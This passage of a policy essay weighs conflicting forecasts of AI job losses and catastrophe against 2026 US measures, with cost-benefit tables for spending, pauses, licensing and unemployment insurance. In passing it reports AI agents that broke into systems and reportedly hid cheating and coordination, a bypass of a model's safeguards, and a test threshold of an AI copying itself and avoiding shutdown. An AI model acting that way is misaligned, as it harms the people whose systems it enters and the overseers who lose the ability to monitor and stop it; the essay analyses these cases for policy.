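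But more concern doesn't necessarily mean more support for government action. For *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 American adults. Participants read randomly assigned forecasts of when AI would be able to automate much of the workforce, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. The survey took place in March 2024, according to ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*, so those dates were two to 36 years away.

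UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that the shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs, but didn't meaningfully change when they expected job losses to happen or their support for policies such as retraining. Amodei's forecast is so much worse than Goldman's because it predicts faster job losses, yet speed hardly affected people's views on policy. Perhaps participants didn't believe the early dates. Some may also have supported or opposed retraining for reasons unrelated to timing.

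Other experiments gave people information about automation itself instead of varying the forecast date, and some had larger effects. *Beliefs about Bots* (2025) summarizes several. Golin and Rauh found that information about the potential for automation increased support for redistribution but had little effect on people's plans to retrain. Lergetporer and colleagues found that workers underestimated how easily machines could do their jobs, and changed their training plans when told. Jeffrey found that how a message framed automation influenced which policies people preferred. The two results on training conflict, but together the studies suggest that people respond more to facts about their own work than to a forecast date for the whole country.

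*What is Work For?*, a four-country survey from October 2026, found that, at least among some kinds of workers, those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more likely to want more redistribution. The paper acknowledges that it can't show the expectation caused this preference. People who already favor redistribution may be more inclined to believe that AI will hurt workers.

Many Americans were pessimistic about AI's effect on jobs before the alarm about extinction began. Lichtenberg cites a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 70% expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56% a year earlier. If such beliefs easily led people to support new programs, Menon and Zhang should have found a larger effect. A government that wants to expand retraining will probably have to argue for the program itself, not just predict a crisis.

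### The alarm of September 2026

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he had resigned. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that his argument was narrower than many summaries of it. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under the pressure of competition, but he didn't call it fake. He also thought private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

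Hubinger replied that Coxon was right. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Coxon's post drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios.

Hubinger's reply said that "we" believed extinction was possible, but the 10% was his own opinion. He gave no calculation, yet many readers thought Anthropic had measured the number. Axios wrote that millions of people had discovered that researchers "calculate" the risk of extinction, and imagined Boeing's head of safety announcing before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Boeing's head of safety would have test flights and records of failed parts to support such a figure, while Hubinger had arguments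 and some worrying experiments.

Axios explains that inside a lab, 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty, and Stanciuc points out that Hubinger's figure was personal. Other accounts left out the distinction. In a popular newsletter article, *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk*, Hopkins (2026) told readers that the company's safety chief had "publicly agreed" and that nobody at Anthropic had denied it. This made an employee's estimate look like an official admission.

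The public had good reason to take Hubinger's 10% estimate seriously, even if he chose that number because he was very unsure. A passenger would have good reason to refuse a flight with a 10% chance of crashing, even if the estimate was rough. But many readers missed how easily another informed person could have said 1% or 30%. Hubinger could have made this clearer by giving a range, with his reasons and the conditions he was assuming.

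In the same week Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, said he expected people to lose control permanently if companies built superintelligence without better alignment methods, and thought most people could then die. He gave no probability, but his warning was easier to use because he named the condition that would have to change.

### Whether the warnings serve the companies

Some people saw Hubinger's post as fear marketing because Anthropic was weeks away from a stock market listing that could value it at $2 trillion. In May, David George of Andreessen Horowitz had similarly called predictions of an AI job apocalypse "unhelpful marketing". The suspicion is reasonable, since a company that says its product may soon replace half of junior office staff is also telling employers and investors how powerful that product is.

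David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House AI adviser, described Anthropic's safety advocacy in October 2025 as "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on ...", according to the law firm Jones Walker. Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Axios' *AI leaders beg* reports that Sacks used the phrase again about Amodei's November 2026 plan for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and government power to block dangerous training.

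Safety rules can favor large developers because a fixed cost takes a bigger share of a small company's revenue. If safety testing cost every developer $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion, but 20% at one that earns $100 million. Rules that apply only to the most advanced developers, such as those Amodei proposes, avoid most of this problem, although they could still slow a rival that was about to catch up.

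But not all of the companies' interests favor alarm. Lichtenberg, discussing why Andreessen Horowitz would want to dispel a reputation for destroying jobs, points out that it invites regulation and makes customers hesitate. When Anthropic announced new tools for Wall Street in May, Amodei mentioned the Jevons paradox, the idea that demand rises as products get cheaper, which George uses to argue that jobs are safe. A company is also unlikely to attract investors by saying that it has no plan for controlling its future products.

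Self-interest can't explain all of the concern, because people without a financial stake, such as Hinton, have also issued warnings. Coxon left the industry, and most signers of the economists' July letter don't work for AI companies.

Self-interest could explain some of the largest numbers. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters, who had little to gain either way, gave a median probability of 0.03% for extinction by 2050. Hubinger's figure, for a much shorter period, is more than 300 times as high. On jobs, the typical economist expects about 5% unemployment in 2030, not 10–20%. A policymaker who ignored everyone employed by an AI company would still find serious concern, but mostly lower forecasts.

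The critics have interests as well, since Andreessen Horowitz and Sacks both invest in technology. That doesn't make them wrong, any more than Anthropic's listing makes Hubinger wrong. But a company's warning or an investor's reassurance is not evidence by itself if they would have offered it whether or not the danger was real. Policymakers have to look at the evidence behind each claim.

### What prompted the American measures of 2026

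Frightening forecasts do not seem to have pushed the US government into making rules. Hinton's estimate and others like it were already well known when President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety testing in January 2025, on the first day of his second term. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* attributes the administration's later change of course to Mythos, the Anthropic model whose ability to find and exploit software flaws became public in April 2026. AEI's *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance* repeats a remark that "no one cared about AI until Mythos" and calls it fundamentally true.

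The executive order that followed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), deals with hacking and contains no probability of catastrophe or forecast of job losses. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models' cyber capabilities are advanced enough to make them "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing.

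Opponents of regulation had more influence on the final text of the order than people who warn of extinction. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how, in May, the White House invited the heads of five companies to watch Trump sign an earlier version the next afternoon. Sacks telephoned shortly before the ceremony, and Trump called it off. Trump later said the order would get in the way of America's lead over China. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the draft allowed 90 days for review, and that Sacks dropped his opposition once this was cut to 30.

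Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Mythos 5 or Fable 5, the version of the model for general use. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said that to comply, it had to switch both models off for everyone. It understood that the government was reacting to a way of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Anthropic said other companies' public models could do the same thing without a bypass.

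Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* says the report of the bypass apparently came from Amazon, and calls the decision "entirely arbitrary" because it followed no formal test or agreed threshold. The government lifted the controls at the end of June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 (Bove, 2026). Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the problem, but critics with no stake in its sales also objected. The libertarian Cato Institute (2026) complained that the government relied on verbal evidence with no reported expert evaluation, and called the result a "licensing system in disguise".

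The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches much the same conclusion, though it allows that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It notes that two weeks later OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and released the model widely only after officials approved. The administration finished its "voluntary framework" in August but didn't publish it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, points out that outsiders still didn't know in October which models it covered. This hasty and secretive process is the best example of bad rulemaking in 2026, and it was prompted by a report about one model's safeguards rather than a forecast of catastrophe.

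Bills in Congress rely much more on forecasts. Senator Bernie Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March, would halt the construction of large data centers until Congress passes laws on AI safety, jobs and the environment. Its findings quote Amodei on entry-level jobs and Hinton's 10–20% estimate. They also quote Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, who expects full automation of most white-collar work within 12 to 18 months, and Jim Farley of Ford, who expects AI to eliminate half of white-collar jobs within a decade. These timelines differ by years, and the bill doesn't endorse any one of them. If it passed, Congress would formally be finding that these people gave warnings, without finding that the warnings were correct.

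The case for the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines incidents with a forecast. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the bill on September 3, five days before Coxon resigned, so the alarm that month can't have prompted it. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a response to "recent events", chiefly the OpenAI agents' attack in July and intrusions by other companies' models. Incidents, like probabilities, can be exaggerated as people repeat them. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) says the agents tried to hide their cheating and coordination, but the outside investigators found little sign that they were hiding from people.

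Those incidents are good grounds for requiring better isolation and monitoring of AI agents. Justifying a permanent ban also requires the forecast that nobody will ever be able to control superintelligence. The definition in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* is also very broad. It includes any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which could arguably cover models already on sale. Developers who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

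| Measure | What prompted it | Role of forecasts | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data center moratorium | Warnings from executives and scientists, as well as concern about electricity use | Large | Proposed in March |
| Executive order on advanced AI | Mythos's demonstrated hacking ability | Small, and limited to near-term cyberattacks | In force since June |
| Export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | A report that someone had bypassed safeguards | Small | Imposed and lifted in June |
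| Superintelligence ban | Break-ins by AI agents | Large, because the ban concerns future systems | Announced in September, not passed |

The two measures that took effect followed evidence about a particular model, and the two that depend heavily on forecasts are still proposals. Four cases from one country are a small sample, and Sanders's bills would have struggled in this Congress whatever they were based on. Years of warnings may also have helped officials see more quickly why Mythos mattered. But a demonstration in 2026 changed the Trump administration's policy within two months, which years of published extinction probabilities had not done.

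## Choosing policies when the forecasts disagree

The Trump administration acted on AI in 2026 after it saw what one model could do. A government that always waits for a demonstration will do badly when the first clear sign of a danger is the disaster itself. But to act earlier, it has to choose between forecasts that differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

When forecasts disagree, a government can weigh expected benefits against costs, take precautions against the worst outcome, choose only policies that help whichever forecast is right, or pass laws now that take effect only if some measurement crosses a threshold.

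### Calculating how much to spend

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much it would be worth spending to make AI less dangerous. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of a year's economic output in response to a disease with a death rate of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

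US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. At that price, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the US economy produces per person in a year.

In Jones's model, people choose how much of their income to spend on safety over a fixed period, usually ten years. The disaster either happens at the end of that period or never does. The risk that remains after spending x is:

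δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here δ₀ is the risk with no spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending could remove, and α measures how quickly spending removes that share. Each extra dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before.

In the central case, the initial risk is 1%, spending could remove at most half of it, and spending a full year's gross domestic product (GDP) would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for a decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The calculation includes only the lives of people alive today. The table shows how the result changes when one assumption is varied at a time.

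| Assumption | Best yearly spending, share of GDP |
|---|---|
| Central case | 15.8% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Money could remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP would remove only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the runs.

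In the central case, the best amount to spend is zero if the initial risk is below about 0.3%. The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction by 2050 is 0.03%, far below that cut-off, while the AI experts' is 1.1%, well above it. But if spending a year's GDP would remove only a tenth of the removable risk instead of half, the cut-off rises above 1.5%, and even the experts' forecast would not justify any spending.

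Nobody has measured how effective the spending would be. Jones also gives a rougher calculation, which assumes that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. It puts the recommended spending at 1.8% of GDP, about a ninth of the central answer. The model also doesn't identify safety programs that could usefully absorb trillions of dollars a year. It is a good reason for governments to spend more than they do, but weak support for any particular sum.

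### How likely a catastrophe must be

A break-even calculation is more useful for judging a single policy. Suppose an AI catastrophe would kill a tenth of Americans, or 34 million people. At $10 million per life, the loss is $340 trillion, nearly 12 times annual US GDP.

A $10 billion policy that cuts the risk of catastrophe by a relative 1% breaks even if the probability of catastrophe is $10 billion ÷ (0.01 × $340 trillion), or about 0.3%. A $600 billion policy that cuts the risk by a relative 10% breaks even at about 1.8%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave medians between 0.08% and 10% for a catastrophe of this kind, depending on the date and the speed of AI progress. Both break-even probabilities fall within that range, so whether each policy is worth its cost depends on which forecast is used.

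| Expert median | Probability | Expected benefit of the $10 billion policy | Expected benefit of the $600 billion policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030, slow progress | 0.08% | $2.7 billion | $27 billion |
| By 2050, slow progress | 1% | $34 billion | $340 billion |
| By 2050, rapid progress | 5% | $170 billion | $1.7 trillion |
| By 2100, rapid progress | 10% | $340 billion | $3.4 trillion |

The cheaper policy is worthwhile in every row but the first, while the expensive one is worthwhile only if progress is rapid. Some of this range reflects different end dates rather than disagreement, since more can go wrong by 2100 than by 2030. A government should use the probability of disaster during the years its policy would be effective. For example, the estimated benefits of a one-off security upgrade that will be obsolete by 2030 shouldn't include preventing disasters in 2080.

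These results assume that we know what each policy would achieve. The next table keeps the costs the same and varies the effect.

| Share of the risk removed | Break-even for the $10 billion policy | Break-even for the $600 billion policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.9% | Never |
| 1% | 0.3% | 18% |
| 10% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 0.006% | 0.35% |

The expected benefit is the probability times the effect times the loss, so a tenfold mistake about the effect matters as much as a tenfold mistake about the probability. The highest forecast in the panel's range is 125 times the lowest, while the largest effect in the table is 500 times the smallest. The panel's forecasts don't include estimates of what either policy would do, so we can't use them to determine which row is right.

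A policy could even increase the risk. Suppose the $600 billion policy is equally likely to cut the risk by 10% or raise it by 8%, perhaps because it pushes development into less careful hands. On average it would cut the risk by only 1%, which raises its break-even probability from 1.8% to 18%. Two people who both put the chance of catastrophe at 5% could then reasonably disagree about the policy because they expect it to have different effects on the risk.

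### The Pascal's wager objection

The philosopher Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of an infinite reward outweighs any finite loss. Narayanan and Kapoor object in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that some arguments about AI have the same form. In these arguments, extinction is almost infinitely bad because it would prevent all future lives, so avoiding it should be everyone's top priority, however unlikely it is.

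They are right to reject that argument. With an infinite loss, the break-even probability is zero, so every policy with any chance of helping passes the test, including opposite policies. The same reasoning could support banning AI, because it might kill everyone, and speeding up its development, because it might stop an asteroid or a plague from doing so.

The $340 trillion example doesn't have this problem, because the loss is finite and some policies fail the cost-benefit test. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism’s Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. They also argue that democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future generations, since that would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now.

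Narayanan and Kapoor extend the objection to finite catastrophes. With billions of lives at stake, they write, even a 1% risk would justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development, and nobody has a sound method for arriving at the 1%. But a 1% chance isn't tiny in the way Pascal's argument requires. People insure their houses against fires that have less than a 1% chance of happening in a given year. And the $600 billion policy fails at 1%, so a large loss doesn't automatically justify drastic action. Only their point about the weak evidence behind the 1% still holds, and it is a reason to test a policy against several probabilities.

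### Precaution

People who distrust the numbers but still worry about AI often appeal to the precautionary principle. Its best-known version is in the 1992 Rio Declaration, in which governments agreed not to use scientific uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

The best argument for precaution is that some mistakes are permanent. A country that adopts a technology five years too late loses five years of benefits, but if it adopts one that kills most of its people, it can't undo the deaths. The second mistake is harder to correct even if nobody can say precisely how likely it is. Jones cites work by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that delaying a transformative technology can be the best choice when its harms are irreversible.

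But the precautionary principle doesn't remove the need to estimate risk. The Rio version covers only cost-effective measures, and nobody can tell whether a measure is cost-effective without some idea of the risk. A stricter version would require governments to always avoid the worst possible outcome. That rule treats a 10% chance of disaster the same as a one-in-a-billion chance, so the objection to Pascal's wager applies to it too.

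Delaying AI can also lead to more deaths. The expert panel expected rapid AI progress to prevent more than a million deaths from three infectious diseases in 2050 alone. In an earlier paper, Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extends Jones's model by adding economic growth from sources other than AI and the option of pausing deployment for safety work. The extra growth weakens the case for accepting high risks, because people still get richer while they wait.

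Precaution is easiest to defend when the delay is short, such as a few weeks of testing before a company releases a model. A delay of decades gives up such large benefits that a government can no longer avoid estimating the danger.

### Policies that help whoever is right

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do more good than harm even if the risk is negligible. Better network security would qualify, because criminals attack computer networks anyway. So would screening orders for synthetic genetic material, which can stop a terrorist who has never used AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also demand that policies be justified to the public, and these can be, because nobody has to accept a disputed probability to see their benefits.

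Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026) make a similar argument about budgets in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, which describes four futures for the US economy. In the mildest, AI raises everyone's income by the same proportion. In the most severe, 6% fewer people work and all the additional income goes to wealthy owners of capital. The three economists consider it too difficult to assign probabilities to these futures and conclude that policies suited to several of them would be especially valuable.

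Requiring a policy to pay for itself at zero risk gives all the weight to the lowest forecast. Suppose a $10 billion security program would bring $9 billion in ordinary benefits and also cut the risk of an AI catastrophe by 1%. It would fail the test by $1 billion, but it would be worthwhile if the chance of catastrophe were above 0.03%, which is lower than any of the panel's medians. Rather than staying neutral, a government that rejects the program is siding with forecasts below 0.03%.

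Policies that pass may also be far too weak if the worried experts are right. They are a sensible place to start because a government can adopt them before the dispute ends, but it would still have to decide what to do about a 5% or 10% risk.

### Rules that wait for a threshold

A government can also decide in advance what it will do if a measurement crosses some threshold. People who disagree about how likely that is may still agree on the response.

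The skeptics in the 2023 adversarial collaboration said they would raise their estimate of an existential catastrophe from about 0.1% to 1% if testers found that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If such a catastrophe killed all 340 million Americans, the loss would be $3.4 quadrillion, and the $600 billion policy would break even if the probability of catastrophe were about 0.18%. So a skeptic who accepts these figures should oppose the policy now but support it if testers found an AI with those abilities.

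The skeptics gave that finding about a 1% chance before 2030, so by their estimate, a law that automatically imposed the policy if the finding came would have an expected cost of only about $6 billion by then. Worried experts should like the law too, because they consider the finding much more likely and would already have the policy ready.

The weak point of threshold rules for AI is measurement. A test can miss a dangerous ability, and a company with a model to sell has good reason to dispute the result. In 2026 Anthropic took about seven months to discover one of its own models' intrusions. A threshold is useless if a disaster is the first sign that a model has crossed it. Legislators can also repeal a rule just when it starts to cost money. Threshold rules therefore need outside testers with access to the models, and an agency that already has the legal power to act on what the testers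 find.

### Insurance, basic income and the job-loss forecasts

Thresholds work better for unemployment, because a statistical agency measures it every month and AI companies don't control the result. Suppose Congress extended unemployment benefits automatically whenever unemployment rose well above normal. The extension would cost almost nothing if unemployment stayed near 4%. At 10%, about 17 million people would be out of work, and paying half of them extended benefits of $20,000 a year would cost about $170 billion a year, but they would badly need the money.

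A permanent basic income of $1,000 a month for 270 million adults would cost about $3.2 trillion a year before taxes recovered any of it. That is more than a tenth of US output, and the government would owe it whether unemployment was 4% or 20%. Congress would have to pass new taxes and commit to the payments before anyone knew which forecast was right. People would also plan their lives around the income, which would make it hard to end.

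A government also can't assume that growth from AI will cover the cost. In the mildest scenario that Dynan and colleagues describe, federal debt would still be higher after 30 years than it is today. Faster growth would leave it 39 percentage points of GDP below official projections, but most of that improvement comes from assuming that public spending won't keep up with incomes.

In June, Anthropic (2026) published a plan that matches policies to the unemployment rate. At about 5%, the company recommends training grants, wage insurance and investment accounts for every American. At about 10%, it would add longer unemployment benefits, payments for people who have exhausted them, and rules that slow the pace at which companies replace workers. It would consider a basic income only if unemployment passed its historical peaks, and it does not endorse one. Anthropic has an interest in appearing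 prepared for job losses that its products might cause, but the plan's structure is sensible because it reserves the most expensive measures for when the evidence is strongest.

The unemployment rate is a poor trigger on its own, though, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. If displaced workers stop looking, as economists expect, Anthropic's second stage might never begin. The company advises governments to watch labor force participation and wages too, but sets no thresholds for them. The share of adults aged 25 to 54 who have jobs would be a better trigger, because it falls when people lose their jobs, whether or not they look for new ones, and population aging barely affects it.

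Existing triggers also work badly. Since 1970, a US program has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. According to Anthropic, it often starts late and unevenly, and Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. Third Way, a center-left think tank, wants support to expand automatically when layoffs spike. That would help in a recession, but it would do little for young people who have never had a job, since they usually can't claim unemployment insurance.

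Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* adds that confusing rules and a complicated application process keep many eligible workers from claiming benefits. The think tank concludes that the system isn't ready for broad structural changes in the labor market. Expanding unemployment insurance therefore costs little if the alarming forecasts are wrong, but would only partly help if they are right.

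### Whether retraining works

Economists in the 2026 survey by Karger and colleagues preferred narrow measures to broad ones. Of these economists, 71.8% supported retraining for workers affected by AI, 37.4% a universal basic income and 13.7% a job guarantee. The general public favored both the narrow and the broad measures.

These preferences fit the economists' forecasts. Someone who expects about 5% unemployment has little reason to want the government to guarantee everyone a job or an income. The 71.8% therefore reflects what economists would do about the mild disruption they expect, and is weaker evidence of what they would want if Amodei turned out to be right.

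Retraining, their favorite policy, has a mixed record. Research reviewed by Anthropic found uneven results from traditional government programs, but significant income gains from shorter ones that train people for particular employers and industries. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) says the United States spends little on training compared with other rich countries and gets a poor return, partly because courses are slow to respond to what employers need.

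The closest precedent is Trade Adjustment Assistance, which the government set up more than 60 years ago for workers who lost their jobs to imports. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) reports that the program failed to reach many of the people it was meant to help. Workers qualified only if the Labor Department agreed that trade had contributed to their job loss. Such a rule would cause even more trouble in a program for AI, because economists with millions of payroll records still can't agree which losses AI caused. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* avoids this problem by proposing a stronger safety net for anyone who loses a job, whatever the reason.

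Wage insurance, one part of the trade program, did better. It pays people part of the difference if they take a new job for less money. If a worker who earned $60,000 accepts a job at $45,000, a program that covers half the gap would pay $7,500 a year for a limited time. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Hyman, Kovak and Leive, which found that wage insurance shortened unemployment by an average of 1.26 quarters, or nearly four months, and raised workers' total earnings by more than $18,000. The program also paid for itself. Results from Canada and Germany were less encouraging, so the American finding may not hold everywhere.

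Solon and Gramm argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that such safety nets have failed before and could leave millions of people idle. The trade program's record supports their claim about past failures. Their warning about idleness is weaker, because the research Anthropic cites found that longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work during the Great Recession and the pandemic.

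Retraining and wage insurance work only if displaced workers have other jobs to go to. If AI could do nearly everything, it might learn people's new occupations before they finished retraining. Anthropic accepts that retraining and job-search help may fail to restore full employment in that case. Retraining is therefore a good response to Goldman's forecast but not to the most extreme ones.

### The 2026 proposals

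Brookings sorts proposals into "brakes" that slow automation, "steers" that influence workers' and employers' choices, "buffers" that soften the loss of a job, and "shifts" that change the role of paid work. The report recommends combining all four, but some depend more on the forecasts than others. Training more nurses, a steer, makes sense even if AI displaces nobody, because the United States already has a nursing shortage. Illinois adopted a brake when it banned replacing community college teachers and mental health professionals with AI. If AI's effect on jobs is mild, such a ban mostly makes services more expensive, unless it also protects students or patients.

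Other proposals stay close to the narrow measures that economists favor. Brookings' *Workforce policy for the age of AI* calls for targeted policies that adapt as evidence arrives. Litan's *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* works out the cost of a new kind of insurance for workers whose jobs AI disrupts. In November, Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argued for helping workers now despite uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses. That argument is right for wage insurance or a better benefits system, which would help in an ordinary recession, but it doesn't justify a permanent program that only a severe forecast could support.

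### What it costs to wait

Waiting for evidence suits job loss better than catastrophe because governments can see job losses as they happen and repair much of the damage with money. Suppose a million people run out of benefits six months before Congress acts, and each goes without $1,500 a month. Congress could later pay them the missing $9 billion, but it couldn't undo evictions or lost careers. Some of the telephone operators AT&T replaced were still worse off ten years afterwards.

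Governments can delay the payments but have to start preparing for them now. During the pandemic, many states took months to deliver emergency benefits because their computer systems were old. Investment accounts also have to start early because they grow slowly. At a 5% annual return, $5,000 grows to only about $6,400 in five years, so accounts opened now would be little help if Amodei's forecast came true by 2030.

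For catastrophe, the cost of waiting depends heavily on the forecast. If a 5% chance of catastrophe is spread evenly over the years to 2050, delaying the $600 billion policy that removes 10% of the risk by a year gives up about $71 billion in expected benefits and saves about $18 billion in interest at 3%. If the chance is only 1%, a year's delay gives up $14 billion and still saves $18 billion, so waiting is slightly better.

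The risk of catastrophe probably varies over time. If most of it comes from systems that don't exist yet, a government loses little by waiting this year, provided that clear evidence arrives before those systems do. A government that misses the first warning of rising unemployment will get another the following month, but after a catastrophe there may be nobody left to compensate and no chance to apply what people have learned.

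### Which policies depend most on a forecast

The policies that governments are considering for AI safety differ in how much they would cost if the danger turned out to be small.

| Policy | Main cost if the danger is small | Dependence on a catastrophe forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Staff time and some loss of secrecy | Very low |
| Outside testing | Fees and short delays | Low |
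| Liability for harm | Insurance and extra caution | Low |
| Licensing | Longer delays, less competition and arbitrary decisions | Moderate to high |
| Pause | Years of lost benefits | High |
| Permanent ban | All later benefits of the banned systems | Very high |

Incident reporting is worthwhile even for someone who considers extinction from AI impossible, since companies and their customers need to know about break-ins. The reports also provide evidence that could narrow the dispute. Outside testing costs more, but it can reveal ordinary security flaws, and threshold rules can't work without it.

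Liability requires almost no forecasting, because courts act after harm has happened. That also makes it weak against the largest disasters. A company worth $2 trillion could pay for only about 0.6% of a $340 trillion loss, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent such a loss. Liability is better suited to disasters that kill dozens of people or cost billions of dollars, which most of the expert panel expects by 2050.

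Licensing bars a company from releasing a model until officials approve it. The case for it is strongest if a single release could do irreversible harm, but the claim that one could is itself a forecast. Licensing can also be very burdensome when nobody outside the government knows the rules, as happened under the improvised American system of 2026.

Whether a pause is worthwhile can depend on which forecast is used. In the mildest scenario that Dynan and colleagues describe, AI makes the US economy about 5% larger after ten years. A ten-year pause that gave up all of that growth would cost about $7 trillion in lost output during the decade. If the pause removed all risk of a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of Americans, it would break even if the probability of that catastrophe were about 2%, or about 0.2% for extinction. The pause would be justified by the 1.1% chance of extinction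 by 2050 that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, but not by the superforecasters' 0.03%.

Even that comparison overstates the benefit of a pause, because stopping for ten years postpones the risk and may not remove any of it. The benefit depends on what safety researchers achieve in the meantime and on whether other countries stop too. If a pause removed only half the risk, the probability of catastrophe would have to be twice as high for the pause to break even.

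Legislators who want to stop development but doubt that the banned systems will always be uncontrollable could write conditions for lifting the ban into the law, such as passing a safety test that outside experts agree on beforehand.
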